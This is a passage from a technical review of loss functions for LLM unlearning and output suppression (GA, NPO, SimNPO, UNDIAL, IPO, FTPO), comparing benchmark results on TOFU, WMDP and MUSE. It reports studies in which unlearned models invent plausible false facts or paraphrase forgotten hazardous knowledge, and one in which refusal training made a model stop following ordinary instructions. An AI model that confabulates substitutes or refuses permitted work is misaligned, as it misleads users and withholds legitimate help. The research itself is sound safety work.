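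Developers also can't use forget quality to decide when to stop in practice, because computing it requires the never-trained reference model, and a developer who had that model could use it instead of unlearning. The 2024 comparison used forget quality to select each method's best pass, an advantage developers wouldn't have, and GA still failed on the 5% and 10% sets. However, the researchers measured those runs only once per pass, or about every 6 steps on the 5% set and every 12 on the 10% set, so they could have missed a peak as brief as the one on the 1% set.

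Sometimes there may be no good point at which to stop training. Ji and colleagues trained a model with GA and a KL retain term to forget Isaac Newton, then asked it when and where Newton, Aristotle and Geoffrey Hinton were born. The retain data included Aristotle but not Hinton. After one pass, the model still answered correctly about Newton. After five, it declined to answer about both Newton and Hinton, but still answered correctly about Aristotle. After ten, all three answers broke down into repetitions of "Christmas". These are selected examples, but none of the three checkpoints had forgotten Newton while retaining knowledge of Hinton.

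Label smoothing, which softens GA by spreading some of the training target over other tokens, has a setting that is just as hard to choose in advance. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that the best amount of smoothing depends on the model, the forget data and the ordinary data, and keeps changing during training.

NPO can be seen as an automatic form of early stopping, with a separate stopping point for each example. In their gradient study, Wang and colleagues found that NPO removes knowledge less forcefully than GA but also does less harm to knowledge the model should keep. They judged that the benefit outweighed the harm when *b* was 1 or 2. The developer still has to tune *b*, but a slightly wrong *b* does less damage than a few extra steps of GA.

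### Which advantages survived

The finding that NPO collapses more slowly than GA has held up best in later work, at least when training includes a retain term, but NPO's advantage over a well-tuned version of GA has not held up.

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on tuning. One method may forget more than another simply because it damages the model more, so the researchers wanted to compare methods at roughly equal retained ability. After unlearning, they averaged the new weights with the starting model's weights, giving the new weights as large a share as they could while keeping most of the performance on retained data. They then measured extraction strength, which is high if the model can complete a memorized answer word for word from a short opening. The table gives the extraction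 strength remaining on the forget set for Llama-2-7B, where lower is better.

| Forget set | Before unlearning | GA alone | GA with a KL retain term | GA with prediction loss on the retain set | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Gradient ascent (GA) alone did badly on the two larger sets (5% and 10%). Averaging can repair a collapsed model, but it also brings back much of what the model was supposed to forget. With a KL retain term, GA beat negative preference optimization (NPO) on all three sets, though only narrowly at 5%. On the smaller model Phi-1.5, NPO did better than GA with the KL term at 1% and 10%, and the two tied at 5%. The retain term explains more of these differences than whether the objective saturates.

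The same researchers tested early stopping on GA with the KL term. On Llama-2-7B, early stopping lowered the remaining extraction strength from 0.10 to 0.02 on the 5% set, but only from 0.28 to 0.22 on the 10% set. Tuning the learning rate did not change either figure. So early stopping can help a lot, but they found that it helps less on harder tasks.

NPO's shrinking gradient slows the loss of utility but does not prevent it. In Ji and colleagues' runs on the 10% set, GA alone ended with a utility of 0, compared with 0.26 for NPO alone and 0.53 for NPO with prediction loss on the retain set. On the 5% set, however, NPO alone had lower utility than GA (0.19 compared with 0.37), although its forget quality was far higher (0.68 compared with 0.05).

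Model utility can also greatly understate the damage. In Fan and colleagues' runs on the 5% set, NPO with a retain term lowered utility only from 0.62 to 0.57, but the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones for the retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.47. Utility stayed high because the model had lost almost nothing on real authors and general facts.

Outside TOFU, NPO often removes too little knowledge. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and researchers usually pair it with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Guessing scores about 25% on either. In *CALIBURN*'s experiments without retain data, GA lowered the biology score from 64% to 25% but also lowered MMLU from 58% to 25%. NPO kept MMLU at 57% but lowered the biology score only to 63%. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM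 Unlearning* reports that after NPO, the biology score was 53% and the cybersecurity score had risen from 39% to 46%.

The length of the training texts may be part of the reason. NPO's weight depends on the total drop in a text's log-probability, and *CALIBURN*'s WMDP texts ran to as many as 512 tokens. With *b* = 0.1, the weight on a text that long falls to one half once the average token has lost about 2% of its probability. But length cannot explain everything. When *CALIBURN* replaced the full text of the Harry Potter books with 132 short question-and-answer pairs, NPO made the model forget less, whereas the length explanation predicts that it would forget more. The question-and-answer dataset was also much smaller, so the comparison does not isolate length.

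### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues, who include three of NPO's four inventors, attribute NPO's faults to its comparison with the starting model. Because the weight starts at 1 on every example, NPO behaves like GA during the early passes, when it can do much of its damage. They also found that NPO did worse on short answers, with a forget quality on the 5% set of TOFU of 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half.

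They interpret this as too little forgetting of the short answers. It could also be too much, since NPO keeps training against short answers the longest, and forget quality falls whether the model forgets too little or too much.

Their replacement, SimNPO, drops the starting model and adjusts for length. If *P* is the current probability of an answer and *L* is its length in tokens, the loss is

(2/*b*) · log(1 + *P*^(*b*/*L*))

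and its slope with respect to the answer's log-probability is

(1/*L*) · 2*P*^(*b*/*L*) / (1 + *P*^(*b*/*L*)).

*P*^(1/*L*) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the push now fades as the typical token's probability falls, rather than as the whole answer's probability falls. If the probability of every token in an answer drops from 0.9 to 0.33, SimNPO's weight with *b* = 2 drops to about 22% of its initial value, whether the answer has one token or fifty.

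On the 5% set, Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO, with almost equal utility. SimNPO preserved much more knowledge on MUSE Books, a benchmark for unlearning the Harry Potter novels. The score on retained knowledge fell from 67 to 48 under SimNPO and to 24 under NPO.

The improvement on TOFU does not look robust. In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, SimNPO's forget quality on the same 5% set was about 0.0001, compared with 0.05 for NPO. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO often drifts far from the starting model and loses a lot of utility, even with a retain term. The suggested cause is that nothing in the loss keeps the model close to where it started. The comparison with the starting model, which Fan and colleagues removed, may therefore have had benefits as well as drawbacks.

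### Weighting each token

A loss can weight tokens by how much forgetting remains or by how much they matter to the answer. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* calls these "saturation" and "importance". The saturation weight is *p*/(*p* + 1), where *p* is the token's current probability, so it falls to zero as the token becomes unlikely. To set the importance weights, the researchers labeled the key words in TOFU's answers by hand and gave them a fixed weight of 0.7, with 0.3 for the other words. Because these weights don't shrink during training, comparing the two methods comes close to a direct test of a saturating loss against a non-saturating one.

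Both kinds of weight preserved more than unweighted GA, though the result is hard to interpret. According to the paper's discussion, saturation weights give better retention and importance weights give more complete removal, but its table for the 1% forget set shows the reverse. On Llama-2-7B, extraction strength on retained data was 0.39 with saturation weights and 0.41 with importance weights. On the forget set, it was 0.06 and 0.09, respectively. The differences are small, and combining the weights gave the best retention (0.43).

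The same analysis found that NPO and SimNPO both act mainly through saturation, contrary to an earlier suggestion by Wang and colleagues that NPO concentrates on key tokens. The researchers then built SatImp, which multiplies GA's push on each token by *p*⁵(1 − *p*). On the 5% set with Llama-2-7B, SatImp had better extraction strength than NPO on both the forget set (0.003 compared with 0.11) and retained data (0.69 compared with 0.58). But its forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 0.05 for NPO, because it had suppressed the answers well beyond the level of a model never trained on them. That may be acceptable for a secret that nobody should be able to extract, but it fails TOFU's original standard.

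*CALIBURN*, first released under the name CATNIP, also weights tokens separately and does without the starting model. In place of the starting probability it uses 1 − *p*, so the weight on each token becomes

*b* · *p*^*b* / (*p*^*b* + (1 − *p*)^*b*).

With *b* = 2, a token's weight falls from about 2 when its probability is near 1 to 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.1. The push therefore fades much sooner than NPO's would on a single token.

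Without retain data, CALIBURN lowered the WMDP biology score from 64% to 28% and the MMLU score from 58% to 51%. SimNPO reached 27% on biology, but its MMLU score was 47%. RMU, an older method that scrambles the model's internal activations, kept MMLU at 57% with a biology score of 32%, but it used retain data. The CALIBURN paper reports the best of several settings for each method, though it is comparing its own method with rivals.

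They also tested the design on the 132 question-and-answer pairs about Harry Potter by undoing each of its two changes, and found that both helped. The full method lowered the model's score for knowledge of the books from 40 to 0.7. When they restored the starting model in place of 1 − *p*, the score fell only to 21, and when they went back to one weight for each whole answer, it fell only to 35. MMLU stayed between 59% and 60% throughout.

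## Losses that aim at a set level instead of zero

Saturating losses push less as the unwanted answer becomes rare, but they still push its probability toward zero. A target-anchored loss lets the developer choose a different endpoint, and choosing it is the hard part. The simplest version trains the model to match a full probability distribution by minimizing KL(target‖model). As with CE-U, the gradient on each token's logit is *p* − *t*, where *p* is the model's probability for that token and *t* is the target's.

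### Removing one token and holding the rest in place

In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) looked for the smallest change that stops a model from producing certain outputs. Their target is the distribution closest to the starting model, measured by KL(new‖starting), that gives those outputs zero probability. It is computed by setting the unwanted token's probability to zero and scaling up the others in proportion. If the starting model gives "historical" 0.6, "literary" 0.3 and "romance" 0.1, and "historical" is the unwanted token, the targets are 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

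The training data are the starting model's outputs, in which a person or a classifier has marked the unwanted tokens. The model learns to match the adjusted distribution at each marked token and the starting model's distribution at every other token.

On the unwanted token, the target is zero and the push equals the token's probability *p*, as in unlikelihood training and CE-U. The loss therefore saturates on that token and aims at a set level only on the others. CE-U recomputes its target from the current model, so it doesn't correct drift among the other tokens. If the three probabilities have drifted to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, CE-U pushes "literary" up toward 0.95, while targeted negative training pushes it down toward 0.75.

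Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi tested this on a 220-million-parameter model that wrote toxic language in 8.2% of its replies to online comments. They compared methods that had cut this rate by at least three quarters, scoring each method's replies against the starting model's with BLEU, which measures word overlap from 0 to 100. The best variant scored 61, unlikelihood training 37 and gradient ascent (GA) 14, even though the last two included ordinary prediction loss on the acceptable tokens. Unlikelihood training also produced 1,122 stray question-mark tokens, compared with 3 for the best variant.

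The method was less effective at removing invented facts from news summaries. The comparison at a three-quarters reduction includes only one variant of the method, which had an overlap score of 49, against 50 for unlikelihood training. On a larger, billion-parameter model, the older losses preserved more of the original text once the reduction passed 50%, though they added more obvious errors.

Training with KL(target‖model) changed the model least but could remove only part of the unwanted behavior. Training with the reverse, KL(model‖target), removed more. One likely reason is that the researchers replaced the target's zero with about one in a million to keep KL(model‖target) finite. At *p* = 0.01, it then gives a push of about 0.09, compared with 0.01 for KL(target‖model).

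Scaling up the other tokens' probabilities also makes unmarked bad tokens more likely. If "romance" is wrong too, its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

### Lowering one logit

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains the model toward a fixed target that can leave the unwanted token some of its probability. It computes this target by taking the starting model's logits, subtracting a number γ from the logit of the token to be forgotten, and applying softmax.

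Subtracting γ divides the token's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *e*^γ. With γ = 3, the odds fall by a factor of 20. A token with probability 0.5 then has a target of 0.05, but a memorized token at 0.99 has a target of 0.83 and is still the most likely choice. With γ = 10, the memorized token's target falls to 0.0045. As γ grows, UNDIAL's target approaches the target used in targeted negative training.

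Dong and colleagues tested several strength settings on a 125-million-parameter model that had memorized passages from its training data. In the table, extraction measures how much of the memorized text the model still reproduces, and MAUVE measures how closely its other writing resembles human text. The strength settings can't be compared between methods.

| Method | Strength | Extraction (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
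|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| GA | 1 | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| GA | 3 | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| NPO | 2 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL | γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL | γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL | γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 |

For mild forgetting, UNDIAL was no better than negative preference optimization (NPO). For strong forgetting, writing from the NPO-trained model collapsed, while writing from the UNDIAL-trained model did not. Tripling γ from 10 to 30 made little difference, as expected, because the target probability for the unwanted token is already close to zero at 10. UNDIAL's stability at these settings therefore can't come from leaving the token at a moderate probability. It more likely comes from the fixed targets for all the other tokens and a push that weakens as the model nears its targets. Strong UNDIAL still did damage, lowering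 MAUVE by more than a third.

### A distribution that moves with the model

*As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also builds an adjusted distribution, but recomputes it as the model changes. The method is meant to fix a weakness of direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of math solutions that differ by a single digit. Suppose a model that began with no preference now gives the right digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. The gap in log-probability is 2.8 nats, so with *b* = 0.1 DPO's weight on the pair has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.43.

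The bidirectional negative feedback loss needs no pairs. If a token in a bad reply started at probability *p*₀ and has since fallen to *p*, the push on it is *p*(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀, divided by the length of the reply. Apart from the length factor, this equals GA's push at the start and then falls linearly to zero as *p* does. The loss is called "bidirectional" because the push fades whether the token's probability rises or falls from its starting value.

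Although this loss has a target distribution, it is a saturating loss, because nothing stops the token's probability from falling to zero. It pushes the probability down as unlikelihood training does, but with the strength multiplied by (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀, where *p*₀ is the starting probability. For a token that started at 0.9, the multiplier is one ninth, so the loss would act slowly on memorized answers. Mao and colleagues tested it on general preference training, where it roughly matched DPO on open-ended questions and did less harm to reasoning.

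### A word used ten times too often

A target level works well for word frequency because human writing provides one. Suppose human authors use "whispered" for 2% of the verbs of speech in their stories, and a model uses it for 20%. The goal is to bring the model down to 2%, not zero. The table shows three losses applied to this case in the earlier two-token toy model, with "whispered" as one token and all the alternatives as the other.

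| Loss | Push at 20% | Push at 2% | Push at 0.5% | Probability after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.995 | Practically zero |
| Unlikelihood or CE-U | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Fixed target of 2% | 0.18 | 0 | −0.015 | 2.0% |

GA passes 2% after about 14 steps, and unlikelihood training passes it after about 240. A developer could stop either one at that point, but only the third loss stays at 2% if training continues.

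UNDIAL's method needs a γ of about 2.5 to reach this target, which cuts the odds from 0.25 to 0.02. In a library scene where the model would choose "whispered" 90% of the time, the same γ lowers the rate to 42%, so the model can still use the word where it fits. But a γ calculated from the average rate can leave the new average far from the target. If the model chose "whispered" 99% of the time in one scene out of five and never in the others, its overall rate would only fall from 20% to 18%. The developer would have to measure the new rate and adjust γ.

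Training can also push a word's probability below its target, for instance because the optimizer's steps are too large or because training on other words lowers it too. The correction is slow when the target is low. If "whispered" fell to 0.1%, the push back up would be only 0.019, and the toy model would need about 740 steps to return to even 1%. The correction also acts only at positions in the training data, so an overshoot in other contexts could persist.

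For Carmen Montenegro, the right target would have to come from the never-trained reference, which developers normally lack.

### A fixed gap between two answers

Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a target for the gap between a good reply and a bad one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* because DPO has no finite endpoint when the data always favor one reply. DPO assumes that the difference between two replies' rewards determines how often people prefer one over the other. If people always prefer a refusal over "historical fiction", that difference has to be infinite. The best model under DPO then gives the rejected answer zero probability, however heavily the developer penalizes departures from the starting model. Unanimous preferences are common in small datasets. Even if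 only 80% of people prefer the refusal, three raters will all choose it about half the time.

IPO instead maximizes the probability that people prefer the model's reply, minus a KL penalty. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty keeps its force. KL-regularized penalties in reinforcement learning also have a finite target. If *m* is DPO's margin and τ is the strength of the KL penalty, the IPO loss for one pair is

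(*m* − 1/(2τ))²

and its slope with respect to the rejected reply's log-probability is 2(1/(2τ) − *m*). With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The slope is 10 at the start, zero at a gap of 5 and negative beyond it. If the two replies are the only options and start out equally likely, the rejected one ends at 0.7%. With τ = 1, the target gap is 0.5 and the rejected reply ends at 38%.

IPO is target-anchored in the terms used here, though *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*, a blog post about a personal experiment, calls it "non-saturating" because its gradient grows as the gap moves away from the target. The gradient does grow on both sides, but once the gap exceeds the target, it raises the rejected reply's probability, whereas GA would keep lowering it. IPO anchors only the gap, so both replies can still become much less likely together, as they can under DPO.

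The target gap is also measured relative to the starting model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the target gap is too small, the bad answer can stay more likely than the good one even when the loss is zero. Suppose the starting model gives "historical fiction" a probability of 99% and a refusal 1%. A target gap of 5 would raise the refusal to 60%, but a target gap of 0.5 would raise it only to 1.6%.

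### A reported overshoot

The same blog post reports that IPO far overshot its target when used to train Qwen3-8B to stop telling users what they want to hear. In the one run with a full evaluation, the target gap was 5 and the reported gap was 35. The behavior decreased about as much as under DPO, but accuracy on plain factual questions fell from 62% to 47%, compared with 58% after DPO. The post attributes the drop in accuracy to the loss continuing to push the model after the behavior had improved.

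The reported numbers don't fit that explanation. A gap of 35 would give a loss of (35 − 5)² = 900, far above the starting loss of 25. For another run, the post reports a target of 0.5, a gap of 33 and a loss of 0.03, but the formula would give a loss of about 1,056.

The loss and the reported gap probably use different units. The experiment used a Hugging Face training library. According to an older version of the library's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the IPO loss averages log-probabilities over a reply's tokens. A newer version defines the logged margin as the training setting β, here 0.1, times the gap for the whole reply. A logged margin of 35 would then mean a total gap of 350 nats, which would match the target of 5 nats per token if replies averaged 70 tokens. Two of the other runs would have met their own targets if replies averaged 80 and 66 tokens. The three lengths are similar,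 which suggests that these runs reached their targets without overshooting.

If so, the target was probably the problem. A gap of 5 nats per token is much larger than the 5 nats per reply in the original formula. The preferred replies lost 102 nats of log-probability during training, so the rejected ones must have lost about 450. This reading relies on documentation for versions of the library other than the one the author used. The evidence of damage also comes from a single run, because the author ran the full evaluation on only one of four IPO runs, all on the same model.

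### Antislop and overused phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop overusing stock phrases. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in stories by the model Gemma-3-12B as in human writing.

Their training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), gets its data from a sampler that checks the model's writing against a list of banned phrases. When a banned phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and draws again. Each time this happens, it produces a training example with the text before the rejected token, the rejected token itself and several plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia" and "Freya".

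The main part of the loss raises each alternative's logit relative to the rejected token's until it leads by a margin *m*. The default margin is 2, which makes the alternative 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. An alternative with a lead of Δ contributes log(1 + *e*^(*m* − Δ)), multiplied by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 as Δ rises from 0 to *m*, so it stops contributing at the margin. The cutoff is abrupt when there is only one alternative, because the loss divides by the sum of the weights and the single weight cancels out. The gradient on the rejected token's logit then still has a magnitude of 0.5 just before it drops to zero. Yin and colleagues also use a margin hinge.

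Two other terms in FTPO's loss limit how far the logits can move from their starting values. One lets the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives move freely within a small range and penalizes the square of any change beyond it. The other penalizes any change to the logits of all other tokens. IPO constrains only the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, while FTPO also constrains individual logits.

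Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with FTPO and with DPO (*b* = 0.1) on the same examples. GPT-5 graded the writing. The diversity score measures how varied the vocabulary is.

| Method | Phrases on the list | Reduction in banned phrases | Writing quality (0–100) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
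| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Token banning blocks the first token of every listed phrase. If "catatonic" starts with the token "cat", banning the word also blocks every other word that starts with that token. With the longest list, token banning lowered writing quality to 28. The sampler on its own removed every banned phrase without lowering quality, but it cut generation speed by 69–96%.

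The setting of *b* explains part of DPO's poor performance. With *b* = 0.1, DPO's weight falls to 0.1 only after the gap has grown by 22, compared with 2.2 for *b* = 1. In a separate test with 1,000 phrases, DPO with *b* = 1 lowered writing quality by less than 1%, but it reduced the banned phrases by only 75%, compared with 94% for FTPO.

The clearest evidence that the endpoint matters is a test that raised FTPO's margin from 2 to 16, so the push almost never switched off. The reduction in banned phrases rose from 85% to 98%, but writing quality fell from 68 to 20 and the model began repeating single words. The rejected token's logit fell by 7.0 on average instead of 3.9, even though the run with the larger margin reached its stopping criterion after fewer examples.

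FTPO had less effect on Llama-3.3-70B, where it reduced banned phrases by 66%. That model was prone to repetition, so the researchers trained only its output layer. The language model developer Liquid AI later adapted FTPO to stop a model from getting stuck in loops. It reports that the share of looping answers on hard math and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4%.

A model that avoids a phrase in ordinary writing should still be able to use it on request. To test this, Paech and colleagues asked for a 500-word story containing a banned phrase exactly three times. At medium strength, the sampler removed 90% of banned phrases from normal writing but fully allowed them when the prompt asked for them. The researchers report that FTPO also allows phrases when the context requires them, but they give a figure only for the sampler.

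This is plausible because the logit drops by only a limited amount. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word 0.0005. If training lowered the logit of "Tapestry" by 3.9 and left the other word's logit unchanged, "Tapestry" would still be about 40 times as likely as the other word.

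However, FTPO uses the same margin for every phrase, regardless of how often people use that phrase. If every phrase became 90% less frequent, a word that the model uses at ten times its normal rate would return to normal. A phrase used at six times its normal rate would fall to 60% of that rate, and "Elara" would still appear at more than 8,000 times its normal rate.

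## What the model says in place of the suppressed output

Probabilities add up to one, so whatever probability training takes from an unwanted answer goes to other answers. Refusal training and target-anchored losses specify which ones, but gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO) do not. With GA and NPO, the result depends on which other answers were already likely and on how the network connects one word to another. In this report, "collateral output" means text that replaces the suppressed output but that the training did not specify.

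### Where the probability goes

If training lowered only the logit of "historical", softmax would divide the lost probability among the remaining words in proportion to their existing probabilities. *ExPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, derives this rule for a change to a single logit.

Gradient ascent also raises the logit of each competing output by the step size times that output's current probability, so the most likely competitor's lead over the others grows at every step.

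Let *p* be the probability of the unwanted word, *q* that of a competitor, and *S* the sum of the squared probabilities of all the competitors. A word's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change over the vocabulary, weighted by probability. For a small GA step of size η, the competitor's log-probability therefore changes by

η · (*q* + *p*(1 − *p*) − *S*).

This is positive for every competitor while *p* is above one half. As *p* approaches zero, the value approaches η(*q* − *S*), so only words with a probability above *S* still gain. The most likely competitor gains in both cases, but the less likely ones eventually start to lose.

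The table shows the effect of one GA step of size 1 on a four-word vocabulary, first when "historical" is common and then when it is already rare. For simplicity, the other three words start in the same ratios in both cases.

| Next word | Common: before | Common: after | Rare: before | Rare: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| historical | 60.0% | 45.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| literary | 25.0% | 36.2% | 61.9% | 71.4% |
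| romance | 10.0% | 12.5% | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| crime | 5.0% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 8.7% |

When "historical" is rare, it starts below 1%, yet "literary" gains more than nine percentage points. Nearly all of that gain comes from "romance" and "crime", which the training was not meant to suppress.

Saturating losses largely avoid this late reshuffling. From the same starting point, a step of unlikelihood training raises "literary" by only about 0.1 points. NPO avoids the reshuffling on long answers, where its weight fades early, but avoids it much less on one-word answers. Saturation does not affect which words gained while the unwanted answer was still common.

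### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration of probability the squeezing effect. They prove that when GA lowers the probability of one label in a simple softmax classifier, the most likely of the other labels always gains probability. The remaining labels tend to lose more when the distribution is already peaked and when the unwanted label is already unlikely. Language models usually have peaked distributions, and successful suppression makes the unwanted label unlikely.

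They tested the idea on models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization (DPO) on two standard preference datasets. During training, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of replies to 500 prompts. Rejected replies became less likely, as intended, but so did the preferred replies, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences.

The probability had gone to the tokens that the model already ranked first. Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probabilities of the most likely next token at each position of a preferred reply. Over eight passes of DPO, this total rose from −113 to −63. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred replies themselves only from −130 to −90. The top-ranked tokens do not necessarily form a good reply, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability this way makes a model more likely to repeat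 itself.

DPO also pushes the preferred reply up, which cancels much of the effect where both replies follow the same text, as at their first word. Once the replies diverge, DPO pushes down each word of the rejected reply in a context that the preferred reply never reaches. DPO's weight shrinks as the gap between the replies grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, argues that this reduction is often too small when the rejected reply was unlikely from the start.

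Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train the model on the rejected replies before DPO. This makes those replies more likely, so DPO no longer lowers the probability of replies that were already unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained in the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The remedy is reasonable when the rejected reply is only the less helpful of two, but few developers would want to use it when that reply explains how to make a pathogen, because they would first have to train the model to give it.

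### Likelihood displacement

A preferred reply can also lose probability when both replies are a single word, even though softmax arithmetic alone would raise it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call any loss of probability by preferred replies "likelihood displacement". They trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected answers were one token each.

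In every run, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 21 percentage points at its lowest point. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. The shift was less harmful for pairs with opposite meanings. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

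This happens because the network computes every logit from the same hidden vector, a list of numbers that represents the context. Each word also has its own vector, and the word's logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

In a constructed example, each word vector has two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. Let "Yes" be (1, 0), "No" be (−1, 0) and "Never" be (−1.2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.2, −1). Adding that difference to the hidden vector lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.24 and the logit of "No" by 0.2, and raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.2. The logit of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as DPO requires, but the model is also more likely to say "Yes". The example ignores changes to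 the word vectors themselves, which also occur in training.

The same thing can happen with refusals. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each write two replies to every request in a set of unsafe ones, and used DPO to favor refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals, so the training often made one refusal less likely in favor of another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training.

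To find the responsible pairs, the researchers scored how similar the two replies' hidden vectors were, adjusting for length. They trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. This prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding ordinary prediction loss on the preferred replies. They also found displacement with identity preference optimization (IPO), so setting a finite target for the gap between two replies does not prevent displacement.

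### Paraphrases, gibberish and invented facts

When a model has memorized a fact, the most likely alternative to the memorized wording is often a paraphrase. A model trained not to say that Carmen Montenegro writes "historical fiction" might say that she writes "novels set in the past". *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* calls this "spurious unlearning". After NPO, the exact wording had become unlikely, but the model's answers were still much closer in meaning to the forgotten ones than the answers of a reference model never trained on them. The effect was weaker under GA, which eventually damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls spurious unlearning a significant failure of NPO-based methods. In cyber defense, a paraphrase of an attack technique may be as useful as the original.

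*ReLearn* (2025) describes two stages. First, the second most likely token replaces the suppressed one, and it can still reveal sensitive information. If training continues, the replacement token's probability falls too, and the probability spreads over random tokens. The paper illustrates the first stage with a model trained with NPO and the second with one trained with GA. The softmax arithmetic above explains the first stage but not the second, because it implies that the replacement token should keep gaining probability. The second stage probably occurs because tokens share the network's weights, so pushing down one token can also push down others with similar vectors.

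The main methods tend to leave different collateral outputs. The table includes RMU, the method that scrambles internal activations.

| Method | What tends to replace the forgotten answer |
|---|---|
| GA, including with a retain term | Repeated words or symbols |
| NPO | Paraphrases and invented details, or repetition after more damaging training |
| Refusal training | "I don't know", often with the knowledge still present |
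| RMU | Fluent invented facts |

*Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows several of these failures side by side for the 10% forget set of TOFU. When asked which award a fictitious author named Rohani has won, the model trained with GA and a retain term produced "Sorry" followed by repeated "Christmas". Ji and colleagues also saw "Christmas" after using GA to remove facts about Isaac Newton. The NPO model answered the Rohani question with a string of "nor". But when asked which language another author writes in, it replied fluently that she prefers English, which was the forgotten answer, and added that she has also written in Korean. It also gave the wrong name for an author it should have remembered. Qin and colleagues chose these examples to promote their own method, so the examples illustrate the types of failure but not how often each occurs.

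Refusals can also spread to ordinary questions, though the evidence is mixed. In one test of refusal training, a 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers to general questions fell from 1,591 to 1,502, and the share of instructions it followed fell from 99% to 27%. A second model's correct answers fell only from 1,720 to 1,704, and it still followed every instruction.

### Honesty after unlearning

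Those figures come from *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which compares unlearning methods by whether the model is honest about what it no longer knows. The paper defines an honest model as one that stays accurate and truthful about what it should retain, says it does not know when asked about forgotten material, and does not change its position when asked again. Inventing a plausible substitute counts as dishonest.

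This differs from TOFU's standard, under which a model should behave like one that was never trained on the data. A model without that training may well answer that Montenegro writes romance novels, which would pass TOFU's test but fail this one.

Gu and colleagues removed knowledge about biological weapons from models and then asked them 1,200 open-ended questions on the subject. Whenever a model said it did not know, they asked whether it was really sure. They report the share of questions the model refused at first and the share it still refused after the follow-up. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B.

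| Model | Refused at first | Refused and kept to it | General questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1,591 |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 1,597 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 1,512 |
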